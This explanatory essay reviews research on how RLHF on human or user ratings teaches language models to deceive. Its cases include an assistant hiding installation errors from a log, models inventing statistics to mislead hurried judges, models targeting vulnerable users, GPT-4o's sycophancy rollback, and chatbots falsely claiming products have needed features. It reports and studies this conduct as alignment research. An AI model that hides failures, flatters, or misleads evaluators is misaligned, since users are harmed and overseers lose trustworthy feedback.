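In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time and is worth 6 when it does. A visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worse, at −6, because the user doesn't know to fix it. An empty log could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried the installation, and not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they value an empty log at −0.6.

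| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0 | 2.7 |

With these numbers, RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors unless the user thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

Suspicion can also distort feedback. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message, so a sceptical user assumes the assistant skipped it. The policy then learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. They proved that if what happened fully determines what the judge sees, a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't truly best must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best policy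 that doesn't look best.

A developer who knew exactly what judges believe could correct for those beliefs. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action, a version that modelled the judge's beliefs chose correctly in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the user minds the suppression. A developer would have to estimate judges' beliefs, which differ from person to person.

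### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Even judges who can see everything may lack the time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects real people's judgement. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general comparisons of chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, instead of using a learned reward model. These tests imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

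The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers within three minutes and 10 students to judge the programs within ten minutes. They knew the correct verdicts on the answers from people who had worked without a time limit, and on the programs from a much larger set of tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
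|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were barely more correct. The last column covers only problems that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so its results aren't an effect of the trained model attempting harder problems. With the task-specific reward, people's verdicts ended up less accurate than chance.

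The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. On the questions, they invented statistics and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. On the programs, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people tried. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes.

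When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct verdicts instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward. The models are small and old by current standards, which makes the percentages weak evidence about today's systems, but few experiments measure label error directly as this one did. It also shows that a policy trained only against a proxy can learn to exploit the people whose judgments make up that proxy. If the experiment had used those same hurried judges as its gold standard, it would have recorded an improvement.

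Training on user ratings carries a further risk, because some users are easier to manipulate than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked an ordinary sample of conversations could easily miss this.

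### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT after a change that included more user ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update to its GPT-4o model over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

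The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, as comparisons by paid labellers also do, and OpenAI says this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

The ratings may not have been the only cause, because the same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the problem. Its account doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the ratings, so we can't tell from it how much they contributed.

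The failure of OpenAI's checks is better documented. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and went ahead because of the users' response. Those users judged conversations soon after having them, so their approval had the same weakness as the ratings used in training. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its methods to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

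### Replacing the forecast

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show judges the consequences of advice without waiting for them to happen. The method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user does after receiving advice and what happens as a result. The judge sees the simulated outcome before giving feedback.

The argument rests on two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind afterwards, including whatever the chatbot has led them to believe. $U(w,z)$ is how well things turn out on average for a user in that state if the facts about the world are $w$. The foresight value averages over what the user believes the facts to be, and the hindsight value averages over what the simulator predicts:

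$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{user's beliefs}}[U(w,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{simulator}}[U(w,z)]$$

The advice affects both values because it changes $z$ and therefore what the user decides to do. But it changes the predicted facts only in the foresight value. The developer can keep the predictions independent of the advice by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

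For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. One model's listing doesn't give the resolution, and the real chance that the television is 8K is 20%. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0.

| | Chatbot claims it is 8K | Chatbot admits it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's belief that it is 8K | 90% | 20% |
| Customer's decision | Buys | Doesn't buy |
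| Foresight value | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hindsight value, accurate simulator | −0.6 | 0 |

Immediate feedback rewards the chatbot for falsely claiming that the television has an 8K screen, because the customer expects to be pleased with it. When the customer gives feedback after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, honesty is rewarded instead, because the chatbot's claim can affect whether the customer buys the television but not what screen it has in the simulation.

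The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it put the chance of 8K at 40%, the false claim would still score −0.2, but at 60% the claim would score +0.2 and training would again favour it. Liang and colleagues are right that a chatbot can't benefit from distorting a simulator that never sees its advice. But the chatbot could still learn which products the simulator overrates and steer customers towards them.

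### Satisfaction up, utility down

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case, the chatbot can see the price and eight features of three options, while the customer has to ask about the features and sometimes the price. Some features are missing even from the chatbot's information.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was better. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept 1,200 separate scenarios for testing. They trained some chatbots with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and others with direct preference optimisation.

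Because the researchers had set each customer's needs, they could calculate how well a purchase met them. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0. A customer whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1. Otherwise,

$$U = \frac{\text{lowest price of any suitable option}}{\text{price paid}}$$

Suppose a customer needs a phone with 5G. Phone A has it and costs $400, phone B has it and costs $300, and phone C lacks it and costs $200.

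| Decision | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Buys A | 300 / 400 | 0.75 |
| Buys B | 300 / 300 | 1 |
| Buys C | Need not met | −1 |
| Buys nothing | No purchase | 0 |

A customer who overpays by $100 loses a quarter of a point compared with the best purchase, while one who believes a false claim about phone C loses two points.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell sharply. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. In partial hindsight, the judge sees only limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased item had the required feature.

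| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 is possible only if at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Yet they were almost perfectly satisfied when the conversation ended. The other two tasks showed the same pattern with Llama-3-8B. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

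These curves look like over-optimisation, but the labels here can be wrong, unlike those in Gao's experiments, and the utility formula shows when they are. Utility kept improving throughout training under hindsight feedback, which is some evidence that correcting the labels lets a policy train for longer before it gets worse. But Liang and colleagues didn't report how far each policy had moved from its starting point, or continue training until the hindsight reward failed.

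Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, later examined the claims made by chatbots trained on immediate feedback. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each: one where the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, one where it lacked the feature, and one where the chatbot had no information about it. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that it was present in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the chatbot had no information, that rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

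The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate which claims it treated as likely to be true. The answers suggested that training had weakened the link between the model's estimates of what was true and its sales claims more than it had reduced the accuracy of those estimates.

### What buyers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for a shopping study with ten scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their need, rated the service again and chose whether to keep or return the item.

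| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1–5) | Rating in hindsight (1–5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers gave the two chatbots almost identical ratings at the end of the conversation, so a company that tested them this way would have had no reason to prefer either. Once buyers knew what they had bought, one chatbot's rating fell by more than a point and the other's didn't change.

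This is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide a large difference in quality, and that people noticed the improvement even though no person had supplied the training feedback. It is weaker evidence that the method captures people's values. The researchers told participants what they needed, such as an 8K television, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. The chatbots' replies were also written in advance, and nobody had to live with a purchase.

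The researchers also checked whether the simulated judge agreed with people. Thirty participants evaluated each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same store as the simulated judge every time. The simulated customer's decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, since a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it on all ten about once in 20 tries. Majority votes also don't show how much the participants disagreed.

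Some of the improvement carried over to tasks unlike shopping. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on the shopping task, then tested it on existing benchmarks. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, its average score for avoiding false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback. Refusals to reveal private information rose from 62% to 71% with hindsight and fell to 58% with immediate feedback. The hindsight model also did better on TruthfulQA and HaluEval, which test for false claims. The effect on sycophancy was small. The score, where lower is better, fell from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight and rose to 0.700 with immediate feedback.

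### Outcomes the judge still can't see

Simulated hindsight depends on how well the simulator predicts outcomes, but in Liang and colleagues' experiment it still beat immediate feedback when the simulator was less accurate. Utility after reinforcement learning was 0.12 with the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model as the simulator, 0.18 with a 70-billion-parameter simulator, and −0.71 with immediate feedback. However, checking whether a product has a listed feature is much easier than predicting how a move to another city will affect someone's marriage. If the chatbot and the simulator share a false belief, such as that a certain diet cures migraines, the simulated patient will recover and the judge will reward the advice.

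Accurate hindsight can also be incomplete. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it, getting a utility of 0.81. Partial hindsight wouldn't reveal this error, because the dishwasher has adjustable racks and the customer never learns about the cheaper one. As in Lang's examples, the judge sees only part of what happened. Liang and colleagues also tested full hindsight, which brought satisfaction and utility closer together, but real customers rarely see every alternative they missed.

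Some consequences take years. Liang and colleagues proved that a judge who sees $N$ steps into the future can miss a difference in total value of at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. For career advice, suppose each step is a year, rewards run from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The largest possible total is 20. One year of hindsight could miss a difference of up to 18, and ten years could still miss one of 11. A simulator can show 30 years in a few seconds, but the theorem doesn't cover its mistakes, which would probably accumulate over that time. The researchers acknowledge that long chains of causes need more elaborate simulations.

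Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors, but people have to recognise whether an outcome is good or bad. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

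The pattern changed when users had already acted. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Ratings in this group were well below average, as we would expect if hindsight improves feedback. But ratings stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money. Most still held the false beliefs, so asking them again later would have produced another good rating.

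The study is observational, and people who choose to rate a conversation may be unusual. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude, by having it pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite these problems. Picking from more answers did not substantially change the share of harmful ones, so the reward model neither favoured harmful answers, as users apparently did, nor penalised them.

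Longer studies can detect harm that a single conversation doesn't reveal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred a sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel understood. Over the three weeks, users of such a chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives and almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

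The researchers measured these effects but didn't train a model on them. A developer who did would need a comparison group, as the experiment had, because someone whose friendships have become less satisfying may blame their friends rather than the chatbot. Waiting for the effects would also slow training, since a three-week wait in each of four rounds adds 12 weeks. And a chatbot that keeps talking to its users during the wait can influence how they interpret what happened. Using a simulator that never sees the conversation prevents this.

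Hindsight is least useful for values that don't depend on an outcome. Suppose a dying patient wants a frank prognosis as a matter of respect, but a chatbot gives a falsely hopeful one. If the patient never finds out, their last months may go well, and a judge who sees only those months would reward the lie. A judge who also sees that the chatbot lied could object, but the developer would have to decide in advance to show the judge the lie.
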